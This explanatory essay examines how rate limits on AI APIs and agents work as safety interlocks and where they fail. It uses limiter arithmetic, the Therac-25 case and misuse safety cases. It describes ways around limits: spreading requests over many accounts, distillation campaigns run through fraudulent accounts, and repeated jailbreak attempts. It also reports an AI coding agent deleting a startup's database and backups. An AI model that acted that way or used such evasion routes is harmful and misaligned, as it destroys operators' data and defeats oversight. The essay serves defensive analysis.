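# How rate limits on AI queries and agent actions fail as safety interlocks

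## What a rate limit does, and what it means for one to fail

A rate limit caps how many requests a service answers, or how many actions a program takes, in a set time. Operators of websites and networks have long used rate limits to keep one heavy user from crowding out the others, and to limit the damage when attackers flood a server with traffic to knock it offline. Companies that sell access to AI models use them too. Their business customers mostly reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and software called a limiter counts those requests and refuses any over the limit. Developers set similar caps on AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. These caps restrict how many messages an agent can send or how many commands it can run in an hour.

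Some of these caps are meant to mitigate misuse as well as manage capacity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives both purposes on its *Rate limits* page. For capacity, a limit that keeps most customers near their allotted rate most of the time is good enough, and an occasional overrun uses a little extra computing. For misuse, the customer may be trying to get past the limit, and a single overrun may be the one that does the damage. A cap that has to stop something dangerous is being used as a safety interlock, like the device that cuts the beam when someone opens the door of a radiation room. Engineers hold interlocks to their own standard, and whether a rate limit can meet it depends first on how the limiter counts.

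### How a limiter counts

A limiter needs five settings. The identifier is what it groups requests by, such as an account, a network address or an API key (a password-like string that a program sends with each request). The unit is what it counts. The threshold is the largest count it allows, the period is the time over which it counts, and the response is how it handles the excess, usually by refusing it and sometimes by delaying it.

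Anthropic's API uses the customer organization as the identifier, so ten employees with ten keys share one allowance. It limits requests, input tokens and output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Under the lowest published set of limits, an organization using the model Claude Opus 5.5 may send 4,000 requests a minute containing up to 2 million tokens of new text, and may receive up to 400,000 tokens back. The API rejects requests beyond these limits with the standard web error 429, "Too Many Requests", and usually gives the number of seconds to wait before retrying.

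Providers often pair rate limits with quotas, which cap total use over a longer period such as a day or a month. A quota measured in money is a spend cap. Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly spend caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the first of the next month unless Anthropic agrees to raise it. Customers on custom terms have no monthly cap.

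Every one of these settings leaves something out. The unit, for example, may not cover all the text a model processes. Anthropic does not count input text that it reads back from a cache of earlier requests. In its own example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can put 10 million through the model if 80% of them come from the cache. This is sensible for managing capacity, since rereading cached text takes little compute. But the counted tokens are then only a fifth of the model's input, and anyone using the count to measure how much work a customer gets out of the model would have to account for the rest.

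The fixed window is the simplest of three common ways to apply a threshold over a period. The limiter divides time into equal windows, counts the requests for each identifier, and resets the count to zero when a new window begins. It has to store only one number per identifier, but it can let through more than the limit around the boundary between two windows. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, the documentation for a gateway between applications and AI models, gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes, with windows starting at 12:00 and 12:10. A customer who sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11 gets all twenty through, double the limit within two minutes, because each batch falls in its own window.

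A sliding window closes the gap by counting the requests made in the ten minutes before each new one. At 12:11 the limiter still counts the ten requests from 12:09, so it refuses the new batch. To do this exactly, it must store the arrival time of every recent request, which takes more memory and computation.

Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division both use a third method, the token bucket. A token here is a permit, unrelated to the text tokens that models read and write. The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at a steady rate of r permits per second. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes Amazon's version, in which each request uses one permit. Requests are refused when the bucket is empty, and new permits are discarded when it is full.

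From this the most that can pass in any stretch of T seconds follows directly. At the start of the stretch the bucket holds at most b permits, during it at most rT more arrive, and every request that passes uses one up. So the number that pass is at most

b + rT.

A sender reaches that ceiling by letting the bucket fill, emptying it at once, and then using each new permit as it comes. With b = 60 and r = 1 per second, one hour gives 60 + 3,600 = 3,660 requests. The same bucket allows up to 120 requests in a single minute, twice the nominal 60. Operators can reduce this excess by lowering b. Anthropic warns customers that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, which is equivalent to setting b close to 1 and lowers the maximum in any minute to about 61. It also applies "ramp limits", which refuse a sharp jump in text-token use above a customer's recent peak, even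 when the customer is under the ordinary limit.

The differences between these methods matter a good deal to an engineer protecting a server from a burst, but much less for safety. Over 24 hours, the ten-minute fixed window in Cloudflare's example can pass at most 1,450 requests and the sliding window 1,440. The excess a method allows is at most one window's worth or one bucketful, which becomes a negligible share of the total over time. None of the methods holds a patient sender below the permitted rate multiplied by the time. Someone whose project takes 3,000 requests can finish it within the hour under the bucket described above, without a refusal. The bound also applies to each identifier separately, so a person who controls k accounts can send up to k(b + rT) requests, and the formula places no limit on k.

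### What an interlock has to do

*Interlocks for Personnel and Environmental Protection* (2023), a safety code from the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council, describes the typical interlock as having two parts. Sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as switches that cut the power, bring about a safe state. In a rate limiter, the counter is the sensor, the comparison with the threshold is the logic, and the refusal is the final element.

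A rate limit differs from a typical safety interlock in two ways. First, it measures volume, which is rarely the danger in itself. Volume is a proxy for something the limiter can't detect, such as an attempt to copy a model's abilities or attack somebody's network. A switch on a laboratory door, by contrast, directly detects whether the door is open. Second, the safe state that a rate limit imposes is weak. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) distinguishes an alarm, which delivers information, from an interlock, which changes what the system can do next. The collider's interlock dumps the whole beam when it loses a required permit, whereas a tripped rate limiter only makes the sender wait some seconds before continuing.

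This behaviour better fits another category in IEC 61508, the international standard on safety electronics. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains that the standard separates functions that act only when something has gone wrong, such as emergency protection on a chemical plant, from those that work continuously to keep a machine within its normal safe range, such as speed control. On an ordinary day a rate limit works as speed control, but people who cite it as a safeguard usually treat it as emergency protection.

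Engineers have a standard measure for that function, the probability of failure on demand. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines it as the chance that a system fails to perform its specified function when called on. The glossary defines a demand as a condition or event that requires the protective system to act in order to prevent a hazard. For a rate limit, a demand is an episode of the activity that the operator set the limit to stop, and a failure is an episode that continues anyway. The probability is calculated per episode, so a limiter that handled a billion ordinary requests correctly but missed both of the misuse campaigns it was meant to stop would have failed on every demand so far.

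The measure should also include speed. In Sakharov's account, a protective chain works only if its total response time, from detection through logic and signalling to the physical effect, is shorter than the time left before the harm becomes unavoidable. With a rate limit, most of the delay between the start of harmful activity and the moment it is stopped is the time the count takes to reach the threshold. A lower threshold would shorten that delay. But Sakharov also distinguishes failures that block a needed shutdown from false trips that cause a needless one, and each cut in the threshold reduces the first kind of failure while refusing more honest customers.

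### A counter that rolled over

The standard cautionary example of software used as a safety interlock is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used to treat cancer patients in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had dropped some of the hardware interlocks that protected patients on the earlier Therac-20 and relied on software instead.

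A counter caused the second of two accidents at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. The machine had a turntable that moved different equipment into the path of the beam. In the field-light position, the path held a mirror for aiming and nothing to spread or convert the beam. Before firing, the software had to confirm that the equipment was in the right place for treatment. While the machine waited for other parts of the setup to finish, a routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable named Class3. A separate routine read Class3. If the value was not zero, that routine checked the position of the equipment and recorded a fault if it was wrong. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.

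Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold no number larger than 255. Leveson and Turner found that on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the position check did not run. In January 1987 the operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments. The software recorded no fault and turned on the full 25-million-electron-volt beam with the mirror still in place. The patient had been prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000 after two attempts. He already had terminal cancer, and he died that April of complications related to the overdose.

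The manufacturer called the repair simple because it only had to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one. Class3 served only as a flag, so the program didn't need it to count. The company's March 1983 safety analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure in the report. The analysis had left out residual software errors on the ground that testing had reduced them, and a failure probability covers only the causes included in the analysis.

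A different bug, which caused two fatal accidents in Tyler, Texas, also existed in the Therac-20's software. On that machine it blew fuses, and separate hardware circuits that monitored the beam kept it from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist at a Chicago radiation therapy centre noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began practising on the machine, and traced the problem to this bug. After the Yakima overdose, the manufacturer announced comparable protection for the Therac-25, including a circuit to halt the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level.

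### The ways a limit can fail

Harmful traffic gets past a rate limit in one of three ways, described below in the order a request would encounter them.

The traffic may bypass the limiter, with probability g. Anthropic's documentation discloses a mild case. A spend limit that a customer sets on its default workspace (a subdivision of its account) "might not count or stop some usage" there, including usage from certain agent sessions, although the organization's overall limit still applies. The Yakima overdose was the same type of failure. The position check worked whenever it ran, but the fatal setup got through on a pass when it did not run.

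Traffic that does reach the limiter may be miscounted, with probability m. Miscounting here means that the recorded count stays under the limit while the activity the limit was meant to stop continues. This can happen without any software error, as when the limiter counts each account correctly but does not detect that one person owns forty of them. Miscounting also includes cases where the harm is complete before the count reaches the limit.

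The limiter may also fail to stop traffic when the count reaches the limit, with chance e. AWS tells its customers to treat the limits they set as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings", and a limiter spread over many servers can let some excess traffic through for ordinary technical reasons. Both g and e are forms of non-enforcement, but only in e does the traffic reach the limiter.

Put together, the probability that the limit fails on a demand is

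P(failure) = g + (1 − g)[m + (1 − m)e].

Here m is the chance of a miscount given that the traffic reaches the limiter, and e is the chance that nothing stops given that the traffic reaches the limiter and is counted correctly. Because m and e are conditional, the formula does not assume that the three failures are independent. It equals 1 − (1 − g)(1 − m)(1 − e), since the limit works only if all three steps work.

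Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that g = 0.2, m = 0.5 and e = 0.05. Then P(failure) = 0.2 + 0.8 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05] = 0.62. The table shows the result of improving one step and leaving the other two unchanged.

| Step improved | P(failure) if its chance halves | P(failure) if its chance falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic goes round the limiter (g = 0.2) | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Miscounting (m = 0.5) | 0.43 | 0.24 |
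| A reached limit stops nothing (e = 0.05) | 0.61 | 0.60 |

With these numbers, making the limiter refuse every excess request would lower the total only from 0.62 to 0.60, while halving the miscounting would lower it to 0.43. If e were 0.5 and m were 0.05, making the limiter refuse every excess request would help more than halving the miscounting.

The natural way to test a rate limit is to send too many requests from one account and see whether the refusals begin. This tests e and almost nothing else, because the tester uses the main entry point and a single identifier, so g and m don't affect the result. A limiter can therefore pass every such test and still have the 0.62. Sakharov makes a similar point about accelerators: a successful test of one part of a protective chain does not establish that the whole chain will work when needed.

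In any real estimate, m has no single value, because it depends on what is sending the requests. A valve fails through wear, but a person who wants to misuse a model can look for whichever of the three steps is weakest. For a customer's faulty script that sends the same request in a loop under one key, m is near zero and the limit is an excellent safeguard, but for someone who has planned around the counter, m may be near one. An average over both cases depends on how common each is, and would be little help in defending against either.

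### Why a second limiter adds little

Engineers usually respond to an unreliable barrier by adding another. If each barrier fails with probability 0.62 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38, and a few more barriers would reduce the probability to an acceptable level. If the failures are not independent, the probabilities can't be multiplied this way.

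Sakharov gives the correction for two barriers that share a weakness. If q_cc is the probability that one common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are their chances of failing separately when it does not, then

P(both fail) ≈ q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂.

When q₁ and q₂ are small, even a modest common cause dominates the total.

Suppose two limiters in series both count requests by account. If their thresholds are similar, an actor who spreads the work over enough accounts to stay under one limit also stays under the other, so miscounting is the common cause and q_cc = m = 0.5. Suppose also that the limiters otherwise fail independently, an assumption that favors the limiters. From the invented figures, the chance that a given limiter is bypassed or stops nothing is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24. The pair then fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24², or about 0.53, and adding more limiters of the same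 design can never bring this below 0.5. If traffic that bypasses one limiter also bypasses the other, as it would when both guard the same entrance, the pair fails with probability 0.60, only about 0.02 less than a single limiter.

Designers of critical systems have met this problem before, in cases where the shared cause was much less obvious. One old proposal for reliable software was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the premise that programs written independently also fail independently. They found that mistakes were correlated, with people who worked separately sometimes making the same one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) recounts this result in discussing the idea's revival now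 that AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults responsible. In May 2024 guidance on digital controls in nuclear power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a hidden design defect can go undetected in testing and then make the redundant parts of a safety system fail together.

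Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this arithmetic to AI safety, where developers increasingly describe their protection as many imperfect layers. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai were considering methods of training safer models, and tentatively concluded that many of these share conditions under which they fail. There is less doubt about two limiters on one identifier, because they share such a condition by design.

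A second barrier helps to the extent that it senses something other than the count per account. A program that reads requests for signs of harmful content is no less accurate on a single request when the sender has forty accounts. But Sakharov cautions that different sensors may depend on the same final actuator. At the collider, several kinds of monitor may rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, if the program's only response is to suspend the account that sent the request, it shares the rate limiter's weakness, because it acts on one account and leaves the other thirty-nine open.

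## The case for rate limits: they buy time and raise the cost of misuse

A rate limit can be useful even if it is a poor interlock. The probability of failure on demand measures only whether each episode of misuse is stopped, so an attack that gets thirty harmful requests through counts the same as one that gets thirty million through. Supporters of rate limits care about that difference, and argue that a limit keeps an episode small until somebody can end it, slows anyone searching for a weakness by trial and error, and makes some kinds of misuse too expensive to be worthwhile.

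### Limiting the damage before anyone responds

The token-bucket bound shows how small an episode can be kept. Let L be the response delay, the time from the start of harmful activity until someone or something stops it. With a bucket of b permits that refills at rate r, the number of actions that pass in that time is at most

b + rL.

If no single action can do more than h of harm, the total harm is at most h(b + rL).

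Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's email starts sending false invoices, and an employee needs 30 minutes to notice and shut it down. With b = 20 and r = 10 a minute, the agent can send at most 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 emails in that time. With b = 5 and r = 1 a minute, it can send at most 35. Without a limit, an agent that sends 50 emails a second would send 90,000. The limiter can reduce the damage without detecting false invoices, because the employee detects them.

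An operator can also start from the number of bad emails it can tolerate and work out the limit. If the company could cope with 100 bad emails and sets b = 10, it can allow 3 a minute if it responds within 30 minutes. If nobody looks at the system overnight and the response takes eight hours, it can allow only about 11 an hour.

A faster response has the same effect as a tighter limit. Under the looser of the two limits above, cutting the delay from 30 minutes to one reduces the maximum from 320 emails to 30, slightly fewer than the tighter limit allows in half an hour. Some companies want responses that fast. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes comments that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected in early 2026 on how to secure AI agents. A large group of commenters, including the identity-management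 company Okta, wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials that an operator could revoke at machine speed. If revocation takes seconds, r hardly matters and most of the remaining exposure comes from b.

### Slowing down trial and error

A person who wants something that a system usually refuses can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

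1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts on average (p = 0.001), someone who gets 100 tries has a 9.5% chance of getting past it at least once, and someone who gets 10,000 will almost certainly succeed. The table shows how long each number of tries takes under the two limits from the email example.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success (p = 0.001) | Time needed with b = 20, r = 10 a minute | Time needed with b = 5, r = 1 a minute |
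|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 8 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 hours | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 17 hours | 6.9 days |

Setting N = b + rL combines the two formulas. If the failed attempts raise an alarm and someone blocks the account after half an hour, the attacker has a 27% chance of success under the looser limit and a 3.4% chance under the tighter one.

This argument is much older than language models. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, but it protects a bank card reasonably well because the machine accepts only three guesses, so a thief guessing at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, made the same point about APIs. ThreatX's *Lack of Resources and Rate Limiting* (2022) quotes its warning that an API without limits "leaves the door open to authentication flaws such as brute force",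 meaning an attacker can guess passwords until one works.

With AI models, repetition can help with tasks other than guessing passwords. In its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST notes that testers can improve a model's results by running a task several times and keeping the best outcome, if they can check which outcome is right. Finding a software flaw is such a task, and an attacker can check the results too. NIST also distinguishes settings that allow a model many attempts, such as debugging an attack against a copy of the target on the attacker's own machine, from settings where each attempt must be accurate, such as attacking a closely monitored system. A rate limit probably adds the most protection in the first setting, because a failed attempt there has no other penalty.

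The formula is accurate only if attempts are independent. People learn from refusals, so p may rise over time, and the formula then understates their chances. It can also overstate them when some attackers have better methods than others. If half of all attackers have a method that works one time in 500 and the other half have one that never works, the average p is still 0.001, but about half of attackers succeed within 10,000 attempts instead of nearly all. In either case, extra attempts can't lower an attacker's chances, so a cap on attempts never weakens the safeguard.

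### Making volume expensive

Some misuse is harmful mainly because of its volume. One spam message does little damage and earns its sender almost nothing, and the same is often true of one phishing message. The sender needs volume to make a profit, and a rate limit restricts volume directly.

A rate limit raises the cost of misuse partly by making the sender buy more accounts. Suppose a spammer wants an AI model to write a million different messages a day, one per request. The tighter limit above allows 1,445 requests per account per day, so the spammer needs 693 accounts. If each costs $2 to set up and the provider bans it after a day, the accounts cost $1,386 a day, or about 0.14 cents per message. That may ruin a spam campaign that earns a tenth of a cent per message, but it would be trivial for a fraudster whose messages earn a dollar each on average. The account price and lifetime are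 invented, and the deterrent depends on both.

NIST offers a simple way to think about how volume affects cyberattacks. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can in theory carry out 25% more attacks, and the added risk is a quarter of the existing harm from attacks of that kind. If a rate limit let the attacker use the model for that task in only half the attacks, the average attack would take 90% of the original time, and the increase in attacks would fall to about 11%.

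But NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, so the first attacks would do most of the damage and a cap on volume would prevent less than the calculation suggests. A cap could also prevent more, because cheap attacks may attract people who would not otherwise attack.

Copying a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers, also takes many queries. At 10 answers a minute, collecting a million answers of 500 tokens each would take 69 days. Anthropic's lowest published limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allow 800 such answers a minute, so one customer could collect the million in about 21 hours unless they reached the monthly spend cap first. Rate limits can slow copying, but providers set them high enough for customers with large legitimate workloads, and limits that high do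 little to delay a copier.

### Who asks for rate limits, and why

OWASP recommends rate limits in its list of API weaknesses. The 2023 edition replaced the entry "Lack of Resources and Rate Limiting" with "Unrestricted Resource Consumption", but it kept the recommendation. A summary of the new entry, *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption*, advises developers to apply rate limits to all endpoints (the addresses at which an API accepts requests) and to take special care with those that handle logins. A Japanese translation, *API4:2023 制限のないリソース消費 (Unrestricted Resource Consumption)*, rates the weakness as widespread and easy to detect. It also gives a financial reason for limits, because some requests trigger services that charge the operator each time, such as text messages, phone calls and biometric checks.

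OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models includes *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which recommends rate limits and quotas so that no "single source entity" can send too many requests in a set period. Another of its fifteen measures is to limit both queued actions and total actions. Unlike a rate limit, a cap of M total actions per agent keeps the exposure from exceeding M however long the response takes.

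The entry mostly describes dangers to the operator. Attackers may overload the service, run up its computing bill (which OWASP calls "denial of wallet") or copy the model. None of the attack scenarios involves a user getting the model's help to harm someone else. OWASP's advice is therefore good support for using rate limits to prevent overload, runaway costs and copying, but weaker support for using them to stop, say, a user seeking help with a weapon.

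NIST's draft does address that kind of misuse, but it covers rate limits in much less detail. Its voluntary guidelines include a table of example safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking harmful requests and restricting access to risky features, but the table does not include rate limits. The closest item is a recommendation to "place limitations on users and organizations engaging in misuse", which applies only after the developer has detected the misuse. In its appendix on chemical and biological risks, NIST says that basic API restrictions and user verification can manage many of the risks from unsophisticated actors, but does not specify which restrictions.

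The NIST draft also recommends that developers monitor accounts over longer periods for signs of cyber misuse, and suggests drills for responding to urgent cases. Drills shorten L. A rate limit helps monitoring by stretching a large job over more hours or days, during which someone may notice a pattern.

According to the Technology Policy Institute, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for leading AI developers), the AI search company Perplexity and the security companies CrowdStrike and Elastic all argued, in comments on agent security, for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Such a layer always makes the same decision on the same input. FAI and CSET, two policy research groups, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defenses and defeat them more than 90% of the time. Rate limits fit the description of a deterministic layer well, because clever wording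 may get a model to answer a harmful question but does not change the number of requests the limiter has counted.

### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

One way to judge whether safeguards buy enough time is to write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant capable of helping people cause large-scale harm. The threat they consider is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

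A developer can measure safeguards by how long it takes to get around them. It hires a red team, people who attack the system as a real adversary would, and gives them a set of harmful requests to get answered. It records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes. Banning testers would keep interrupting the experiment, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

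The result is a function E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. (Here r is a number of requests, not a rate.) Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a novice would make per day if the assistant had no safeguards, and let p_pre(t) be the chance of causing the harm after t days with that unprotected assistant. The chance with safeguards, p_post, then satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

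In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. This matters because some people give up. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly harm as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. They calculate R once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

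A simplified example with invented numbers shows how delay reduces risk. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant needs 120 answers, at two a day, to reach a 20% chance of success on day 60. The chance is zero before then and doesn't rise afterward. Safeguards add 40 days, half of them from four bans that each cause a five-day delay, so the novice now reaches that 20% chance on day 100. If half of all novices would persist for 60 days but only a quarter for 100, the safeguards cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 5%, although anyone who persists for 100 days still has a 20% chance.

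Clymer and colleagues include bans and identity checks among their safeguards, but no rate limit on users. A limit could be added through E(r). Suppose each of the 120 answers takes 1,000 tries on average, or 120,000 tries in all. A limit of one try a minute would spread these over 83 days, and a limit of 10 a minute over about 8. Anthropic's limit of 4,000 requests a minute would allow all of them within half an hour. If the novice finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any question, the search has to succeed only once, which takes about 17 hours on average at one try a minute. These figures also slightly overstate the limit's effect, because waiting for a script to run takes much less patience than 83 days of work.

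The paper's own testers are under a rate limit that lets them submit an answer for grading only once every five minutes, which prevents them from gaming the score with rapid guesses.

The safety case considers response time separately. The hypothetical developer commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. To test whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many misuse attempts starting at different times, then had a universal jailbreak defeat all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, so a response within one month would come in time. The risk rises slowly because a novice with a working jailbreak still has a long project to finish. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and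 describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the example supports the method better than it supports any particular deadline.

They also say that the method is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond. Even in their main example, the experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful answers a day. A cap on answers would have to be lower than that to slow a novice down, and ordinary customers would not accept it. A higher limit could still slow the search for a jailbreak, but it would not slow a novice who already had one.

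### What the case assumes

The calculations above treat each identifier as one person or program. Under the tighter limit, someone with forty accounts can take 1,400 actions in half an hour instead of 35, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from 3.4% to 75%. OWASP's "single source entity" is the right thing to count, but its entry gives no method for identifying accounts that belong to the same entity.

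The case also assumes that harm grows with the number of actions. A bound of h(b + rL) is reassuring only when h, the harm per action, is small. If a single answer gives an attacker the missing piece of a plan, or a single command deletes a company's records, tightening the limit does not reduce the loss.

Finally, someone or something has to respond. Without a response, L keeps growing, and the tighter limit lets through 43,205 actions in 30 days. An operator can shorten the delay by having the limiter alert staff or suspend the account when a customer keeps hitting the limit. An actor who stays just below the limit will trigger neither.

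## The case against relying on them, and the view that they can be repaired

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic above and still doubt that it describes real limits. The operator in the email example set its threshold by how many bad emails it could tolerate, but companies that sell access to AI models mostly base theirs on their computing capacity and how much each customer pays.

### Limits that follow capacity and payment

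Google says the limits on its Gemini models are partly meant to protect against abuse, but it sets them by usage tier, which depends mainly on payment. A customer enters Tier 1 by linking a billing account. Tier 2 requires $100 in payments and three days since the first one, and Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days. Google's *Billing* guide gives monthly spend caps of $250, $2,000 and at least $20,000 for the three tiers, so a customer who pays $1,000 and waits 30 days can raise the cap 80-fold. Upgrades are automatic, although Google may deny one in rare cases after a review. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, explain that Google uses the tiers to "manage aggregate load" and to help keep access fair.

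Google's service for large businesses ties limits to capacity even more directly. Google Cloud's *Standard PayGo* documentation says that a customer's baseline allowance depends on its spending over the past 30 days, but that traffic can exceed the baseline when there is spare capacity. A 429 error there means that too many customers want the same hardware at once, so whether the service refuses a request depends partly on other customers' demand.

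OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has similar tiers, with thresholds of $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases, according to its limits page. The top tier allows 40 million text tokens a minute on the flagship models and $200,000 of use a month, compared with 1 million tokens and $500 in the lowest paid tier. OpenAI lists misuse first among its reasons for having limits, but its example, someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt the service, is a capacity problem.

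On OpenAI's consumer products, customers can pay to continue past a limit. Cohen (2026), in *Beyond rate limits*, describes how OpenAI merged rate limits and purchased credits into one system for Codex, its coding agent, and Sora, its video generator. The system replaced the question "is this allowed?" with "how much is allowed, and from where?", so a customer who uses up the included allowance can continue on credits. Some subscribers can also buy an immediate reset of a weekly limit, according to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*. OpenAI also gives resets away, and Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026) reports one that marked a growth milestone.

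In May 2026 Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent, Claude Code, for most paid plans and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, attributes the increases to new computing capacity, including a data centre with more than 220,000 graphics processors. The announcement mentions no change in the risk of misuse.

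"Pay more, do more" describes Google and OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up a tier. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and may start new customers on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Payment history has some bearing on risk, since a customer who has paid for a month has left records that investigators can trace. But payment history is weak evidence of what the customer will ask the model to do, and a well-funded attacker can meet all these thresholds.

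### What a count of requests leaves out

Suppose a translation company sends a model ten million requests a month, and another customer sends a single request that gets the missing step in making a poison. If a limiter counts requests or text tokens, any threshold high enough for the company to work would also let the other customer's request through. Sechrist makes a similar objection about agents in *Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents*, arguing that rate limits "were built to manage load", while an AI client can do damage with traffic that looks normal.

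Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that in April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single API call, so a limit of one call a day would have allowed it.

Sceptics also worry that developers who count a rate limit as a safeguard will underestimate their risk. Suppose a developer's filter misses one harmful request in ten, and the developer assumes that its rate limit independently misses one in ten as well. It would estimate that one in a hundred gets past both. But if a single answer is enough to do the harm, the rate limit stops none of these requests, even when it works as designed. The true figure is then one in ten, which is ten times the developer's estimate.

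The same developer may then spend less on controls that examine content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input and output filters and content monitors. A limiter is a tempting substitute because the developer already runs one for billing. But this part of the sceptics' case is a conjecture about how organizations behave. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, recommends rate limits alongside human approval for payments, external emails and destructive operations, so at least some specialists treat rate limits as a complement to other controls.

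### Why a limit built for capacity can still help

Supporters reply that a limiter's effect doesn't depend on why someone installed it. For agents, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes the point mathematically. Let u be the chance at each step that the agent causes a loss-of-control incident, and s the chance at each step that its run ends for any reason, including an incident. If both are constant, the chance of an incident within K steps is

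F(K) = (u/s)[1 − (1 − s)^K].

Raising K never lowers this chance. An operator willing to accept a probability ε can therefore calculate the largest acceptable cap, which is the whole-number part of

K_max = ln(1 − εs/u) / ln(1 − s).

If ε is at least u/s, the operator needs no cap. Here K limits total steps, so it works more like a quota than a rate limit.

With invented values of u = 0.0001 and s = 0.02, an uncapped run has a 0.5% chance of an incident. Reducing that to 0.4% requires a cap of 79 steps, which would interrupt about 20% of runs. Reducing it to 0.1% requires a cap of 11 steps, which would interrupt about 80%. When the hazards are constant, a cap that interrupts a given share of runs removes the same share of the risk. A cap removes much more risk per interrupted run when the danger is concentrated in unusually long runs, such as those of an agent stuck in a loop.

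A cap also gives an agent's operator a chance to intervene. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, describes budgets on tool calls, text tokens and time as a mechanical way to make an agent stop, call for help or undo its work when it reaches a limit.

When people are the source of the misuse, the reply holds under narrower conditions. The harmful project must need far more requests than honest customers do, and the limiter must count all of the project's requests together. Copying a model's abilities meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because the requests can be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That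 averages about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows up to 4,000 requests a minute, so a single customer could send that many in about ten seconds.

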